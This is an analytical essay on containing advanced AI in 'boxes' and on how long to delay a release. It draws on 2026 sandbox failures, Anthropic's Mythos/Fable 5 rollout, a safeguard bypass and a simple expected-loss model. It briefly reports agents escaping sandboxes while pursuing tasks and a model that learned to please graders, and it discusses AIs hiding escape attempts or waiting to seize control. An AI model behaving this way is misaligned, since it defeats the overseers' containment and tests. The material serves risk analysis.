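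OpenAI's agents also found flaws that nobody had known about, so carelessness doesn't explain everything. But all the incidents depended on a connection to the outside, and even an unknown flaw in network software is useless to an AI on a computer without a network. If the agents had been on a machine with no network cable or wireless hardware, in a locked and shielded room, none of these attacks could have reached anyone.

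Such a room might still not hold everything. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers weren't connected to the internet. Somebody probably carried it in on a memory stick. The comparison is imperfect, because Stuxnet had human designers on the outside who were trying to get it in, but it shows that physical isolation tends to fail because the people who work there carry things through the door. The medicine designer's keepers would carry its recipes out every day.

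The other reading is that the boxes that failed are the ones that matter, because nobody does useful work with an AI in a shielded room. OpenAI connected its sandboxes to the shared server because agents needed to install software. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and so that it could see what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. Both were testing for dangerous abilities, and a company that only wanted new medicines would have less reason to be careful. Competition also discourages caution, and Anthropic says its developers are more productive because they give Claude access they would once have refused.

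Some useful AI runs without open access to the internet. In 2024 Microsoft gave American intelligence agencies a version of GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet, and they presumably found it useful. AISI already had detailed network controls in all its other tests. OpenAI says it is building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access. The medicine designer's keepers could copy the chemistry software and the scientific literature onto an isolated machine before switching the AI on. They would lose some time whenever they found they had forgotten something.

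Which reading matters more depends on what the box is for. If the aim is to contain an AI during a few months of tests, people can put up with a good deal of inconvenience, and the failures of 2026 are weak evidence against that plan, provided the isolation is real and somebody answers the alarms. Somebody who wants an AI agent to do profitable work from inside a box for years will almost certainly connect it to something. Boxes used that way have a poor record, even though the agents in them were only trying to finish their tasks. An AI whose goal was to escape would probably try harder and hide its attempts more carefully.

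Strict isolation makes even a short period of testing less realistic. The keepers want to know what the medicine designer would do with a live connection, and they can't find out by watching it in a room without one. They could build a copy of part of the internet inside the room. But Anthropic's research model spent a long time checking whether its internet was real and wrongly decided it was a replica. If models are that ready to believe they are in a simulation, a replica may show the keepers only how the AI behaves when it thinks nothing is at stake.

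## How long an AI can be held back and when the delay is worth its cost

A developer with a secure box and good tests still has to decide how long to wait before releasing an AI. Each month of delay leaves people without a useful AI, and waiting protects nobody once a similar AI is available elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic faced this choice with a model that was dangerously good at breaking into computers. The company worried mainly about criminals using the model, so we can learn more from the case about delaying release than about containing an AI with bad goals.

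### Nine weeks with Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as capable. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was adding about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, and said that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a public release.

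A week later, Anthropic decided that it had sufficient safeguards, and on 9 June it launched one new model in two versions, Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy the model. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company took less than three months to go from finding no safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

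Outsiders had tested the new safeguards, which makes the sudden change seem less odd. People spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break them for rewards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Britain's AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

Anthropic held back the whole model for nine weeks and has held back the model's most dangerous abilities for longer. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on hacking tests because the classifiers keep passing the work to that model.

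### What people fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, went much more slowly. Volunteers maintain much of this software. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

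Anthropic also keeps a running count of open-source flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

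Maintainers fixed about three flaws a day between those dates. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers don't announce every fix and some of the reported flaws won't be real. Nearly two thirds of the reports reached maintainers without an outside check.

The security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has since published more details, but they are inconsistent. It claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard, but Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 in its detailed ledger. Garrity also found that, among flaws assessed by both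 Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

Even by Anthropic's own figures, nine weeks was long enough to find a great many flaws but far too short to fix most of them. Security researchers usually give a maintainer 90 days before they publish a flaw, and a fix doesn't protect users until they install it. For a flaw reported on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the 90 days would have ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 came out.

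This is not a strong argument for a longer wait, because the release didn't end the repairs and, as long as the classifiers work, didn't give attackers the model's full abilities. Defenders can also do a lot with weaker models. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were this fast mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

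### How far ahead the model was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests of hacking into one score and compares models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model turns a known weakness into a working attack.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If that is typical of well-checked software, holding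 the model back helped mainly by denying criminals a tool that was good at writing attacks.

A seven-month lead over the trend suggests that an average leading developer would catch up around November 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic led OpenAI by perhaps four months.

Open-weight models come later, and they matter more here because nobody can put classifiers on a copy running on somebody else's computer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag in cyber ability at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months for the best of them, the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Epoch AI puts the lag in general ability lower, at an average of four months since January.

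British and American government testers examined another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that the results fit the same pattern.

These lags don't directly show when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its estimate is based on models released before the big jump in April and doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat that jump. If open models match Mythos Preview as quickly as they matched its predecessors, they will do so between August and November 2026. If they instead stay the same distance behind the trend for leading closed models, and that trend takes seven months to reach Mythos Preview's level, the date moves to between March and June 2027. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months.

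A company with a big lead in hacking could keep that ability scarce for somewhere between four and 14 months. Nobody has measured the lag as carefully for virology, so the medicine designer's owners would have to guess.

### A guessed address and copied answers

The delay can also end early if someone gains unauthorized access to the model. A group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They guessed its web address from Anthropic's earlier naming patterns, according to The Next Web, citing Bloomberg. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, to make the guess, according to Fortune (2026). They were still using the model two weeks later, though reportedly not for attacks.

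Luckily, the group seems to have been more curious than malicious. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but unauthorised people still got access within a day, without any help from the AI. Each organisation that joins a programme like Glasswing can repair more software, but its staff and contractors also give intruders more ways to reach the AI.

Stealing the model's weights would be much worse than using the model without permission, because Anthropic can close an account but can't recall copied weights.

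A rival can also copy part of a model without breaking in, through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, of doing this to Anthropic. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind American models at exploiting flaws. That would make sense if the copied answers came from a version whose safeguards blocked its hacking skills. If so, classifiers might slow the spread of a dangerous ability as well as its use, but the evidence so far is only an accusation and a plausible guess.

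### Taking a release back

Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check anyone's nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that such a narrow bypass shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argues that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every other model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the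 same exploit.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the trick more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its most capable models before release, in return for what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a fragile truce.

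Anthropic is an interested party, but its main point is persuasive. If weaker models on sale could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 made almost nobody safer.

The episode does show that a developer can withdraw a model within hours if the model runs only on computers the developer controls. This makes an early release less risky when the danger is gradual misuse. Withdrawal would not help against an engineered virus that had already infected people, or an AI that had copied itself elsewhere.

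### A simple calculation

Suppose the medicine designer's owners can either release it today or hold it for *T* months while they test it. They can compare the two choices using six numbers. The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the AI would cause a catastrophe if free | 0.05 |
| *L* | Loss from that catastrophe | 1,000 |
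| *s* | Chance that the tests catch a catastrophic AI | 0.4 |
| *q* | Chance that the AI escapes before the tests finish | 0.05 |
| *r* | Chance that a rival's AI causes the same loss anyway | 0.5 |
| *c* | Cost of each month of delay | 1 |

The unit is one month of the AI's benefits, so a loss of 1,000 is as bad as going without the AI for about 83 years.

If the owners release it today, the expected loss is *pL*, or 50. Holding it prevents the loss only if the tests catch the danger, the AI hasn't already escaped, and no rival causes the same disaster. Assuming these chances are independent, holding for *T* months beats immediate release if

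(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*spL* > *cT*.

With the values in the table, the left side is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 9.5, so a delay of up to 9.5 months is worthwhile. If the tests detect only one catastrophic AI in 20 (*s* = 0.05), the limit falls to about 1.2 months.

Passing months of tests only modestly lowers the chance that an AI is catastrophic, and it doesn't prove that the AI is safe. Out of 1,000 AIs like this one, 950 are safe and 50 are catastrophic. The tests catch 20 of the catastrophic ones and miss the other 30. If every safe AI passes, then 980 pass in total, and the chance that one of these is catastrophic is 30/980, or about 3.1%, compared with 5% before the tests. Almost all the benefit of testing comes from catching the 20 that fail.

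Real tests also fail some safe AIs. Suppose they wrongly fail 5% of safe AIs, each of which would have been useful for ten years, and the owners lock these away for good. The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.05 × 120, or 5.7 months of benefits, which leaves less than four months of the original nine and a half. The loss is much smaller if the owners can investigate a failure and correct their mistake.

### When to stop testing

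The longest delay that is better than immediate release is nine and a half months, but the best delay is shorter. The formula uses a fixed *s*, but in practice testers find the most obvious problems first and learn less each month.

Suppose that testing could eventually catch 40% of catastrophic AIs, and that each month it catches half of those it could still catch. Then *s* is 0.2 after one month, 0.3 after two and 0.35 after three. With the other values unchanged, the first month of testing is worth 4.75, the second about 2.4, the third about 1.2 and the fourth about 0.6. Each month costs 1, so the owners should stop after the third.

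If the testers develop a better method in the fourth month, such as a way to read the AI's plans from its internals, the owners need to reconsider whether further delay is worthwhile. They can't do this if they have committed to a fixed date. But if they set no date, they may keep paying for tests that no longer produce new information, or end testing as soon as the sales department complains.

### Which number each position disputes

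Most of the disagreements about boxes come down to one of these six numbers. The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| View | Number it changes | Longest delay that beats immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in a good box will catch many dangerous AIs | None | 9.5 months |
| A dangerous AI will behave well until its release | *s* = 0.05 | 1.2 months |
| The box will fail, or a keeper will open it | *q* = 0.9 | 1 month |
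| Somebody else will release a similar AI | *r* = 0.95 | Just under 1 month |
| An AI like this is very unlikely to be catastrophic | *p* = 0.001 | 6 days |
| A confined AI can still give people most of its benefits | *c* = 0.2 | 4 years |
| The catastrophe could be the end of humanity | *L* = 100,000 | 79 years |

Because the chances multiply, any one bad number can ruin the plan.

The o3 experiments give a reason to lower *s* for models that have learned to please a grader. The sandbox failures of 2026 suggest that a *q* of 0.05 is optimistic for an AI with a network connection but reasonable for one without. Profit and rivalry push *r* up, and the open-weight lag suggests when it will rise. For a three-month delay, a developer a year ahead of everybody could reasonably use a much lower *r* than one two months ahead.

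The keepers also can't choose the best value of each number separately, because the numbers affect one another. A stricter box lowers *q*, but it raises *c* because people get less work out of the AI, and it may lower *s* because the tests become less realistic.

The release of Fable 5 is most relevant to *c*. Its safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions, so most customers lose nothing while Anthropic keeps withholding the model's hacking skills. If sessions were a fair measure of value, *c* would be 0.05 and the longest justified delay would be almost 16 years.

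They are a poor measure for anyone designing medicines, though. Anthropic's protein designers say that Mythos 5 made parts of their work about ten times faster, and it produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets. Yet at launch, Fable 5 routed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Anthropic planned to give selected researchers a version without that restriction. This would reduce what researchers lose to the delay, but more people would be able to misuse or leak the model.

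### Preparing while the AI waits

The formula includes only what the tests achieve, but Glasswing's main purpose was to reduce *L* by repairing software before attackers had a similar model. Such repairs help even if the tests miss the danger or the disaster comes from a rival's AI.

Suppose that preparations made during the delay cut the loss by a fraction *d*. If the AI doesn't escape first, the gain from waiting becomes

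(1 − *q*)*pL*[1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*(1 − *r*))].

When *d* is zero, the result is the same as before. If the preparations cut the loss by a tenth, the longest justified delay rises from 9.5 months to about 13. The increase is proportionally much larger for people who distrust the tests or fear rivals. With *s* at 0.05, the limit rises from 1.2 months to 5.8. With *r* at 0.95 and the original tests, it rises from just under one month to 5.6.

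This still understates the gain, because rivals could cause a catastrophe even if the owners' own AI turned out to be safe, and the preparations would make that catastrophe less severe too. People who expect useful AI to be released anyway therefore have a good reason to support a delay of several months, provided somebody uses it to prepare. But a tenth may be optimistic. Six months after the first reports, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had told them about.

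### If the danger grows in the meantime

In effect, Cappelen and colleagues use the climber to argue that *L* is larger after the delay than before it. In the original example, waiting and testing removes 19% of the expected loss (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.19). The other 81% remains, and it is larger if *L* has grown.

If *L* is 10% larger by the time of release, the longest justified delay falls from 9.5 months to about 5.5. If it is 23% larger, the gain from delay disappears, even if the delay has no other downside. With the weak tests that catch one catastrophic AI in 20, an increase of about 2.4% cancels the gain. These figures make the argument about the climber look stronger than it did in words, because a fairly small increase in danger can outweigh the benefit of quite good tests.

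But *L* doesn't necessarily grow with time. Once an AI that designs medicines is finished, it can design the same pathogens in December as in June, and by then vaccines or better screening may have reduced the harm. To benefit from a delay, its owners have to stop making it more capable while they test it, which means giving up more than they would by only postponing the launch.

### Never releasing it

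The calculation so far compares waiting with immediate release. The owners could also delete the AI or lock it away permanently, and these options change the answer most when the possible loss is enormous.

An AI that has passed the tests has a risk of about 3.1%, so releasing it carries an expected loss equal to about 31 months of its benefits. A rival would cause the same loss half the time anyway, so the release adds only about 15 months. Releasing the AI is therefore better than never releasing it if it would provide more than 15 months of benefits. A medicine designer that stayed useful for ten years would easily do so.

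With *L* at 100,000, the release adds an expected loss of about 1,500 months of benefits, and ten years of new medicines can't make up for that. For the release to be worthwhile, the risk after testing would have to be below 0.24%. Starting from a risk of 5%, the tests would have to catch more than 95% of catastrophic AIs to reach that level.

The 79-year delay in the table is therefore misleading. Somebody who thinks the loss could be that large should refuse to release the AI until the tests are far better, rather than wait 79 years and release it after it has passed a mediocre test. They also have a strong reason to oppose building it.

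### What economists have added

Economists have built more careful models of the same choice. They mostly study how fast a whole society should adopt a risky technology, so they model adoption over time instead of a single release date.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that could speed up growth in many industries but might also do great damage. Society learns about the danger over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up as people become more confident. They also find that if the damage is large and proportional to how productive the technology is, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly. Faster growth means there is more to lose later, which gives society more reason to learn about the danger first, even though each month of delay gives up more growth.

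Companies in their model adopt the technology too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage. Under the simple formula, for example, if the medicine designer's owners would bear only 1% of *L* but all of *c*, they would want to wait about three days, while society would accept nine and a half months. In that case, leaving the decision to the owners is a mistake even if they are competent and honest.

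Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* shows that the case for delay depends on how people learn about an AI's harms. If regulators discover harms mainly by seeing people use the AI, slower adoption also slows learning, and it is generally better to adopt faster and respond to problems as they appear. The case for faster adoption is even stronger if society can reverse it.

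In terms of the formula, Gans worries that *s* stays close to zero while the AI is in the laboratory. Fable 5 supports this fairly well. Amazon's researchers found the gap in its safeguards within days of the launch, after thousands of hours of testing had missed it, and Anthropic could withdraw the AI and repair it. Staged access is a compromise between the two models, since a few hundred users can find problems that the developer's own testers never thought of.

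Learning about an AI's dangers through use works best for harms that start small. If criminals begin to use an AI for fraud, banks will notice the first few hundred cases. If an AI is waiting for an opportunity to take control, people may see only helpful behavior in normal use, and the first clear evidence of danger could come too late. Releasing it to 1% of customers wouldn't reduce that danger by 99%, because a single copy might be enough to take control.

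In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers when to build superintelligence from the standpoint of people alive now. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because they will all die eventually and a superintelligence might prevent that. He concludes that they should often accept quite a high risk of catastrophe. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

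A rough calculation shows why he gets short delays. About 60 million people die each year, or five million a month. If a superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion of us, the catastrophe is as bad as 1,600 months of delay. With the other values unchanged, the formula for *L* then gives a limit of about 15 months. If the superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the limit is about 12 and a half years.

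Both answers leave out everyone who might be born later. Bostrom deliberately excludes them, but anyone who counts them will use a far larger *L* and accept a much longer delay, or no release at all. Whether to count them is an ethical question that further testing of the AI won't settle.

Bostrom's brief pause before full use comes at the same point as the months in the box, when the AI exists and people can examine it. He thinks a pause can be most useful then, but warns that a badly managed one could do more harm than good. On his assumptions, a month's delay loses the same number of lives whether or not anyone uses it to test the AI or prepare for its release.
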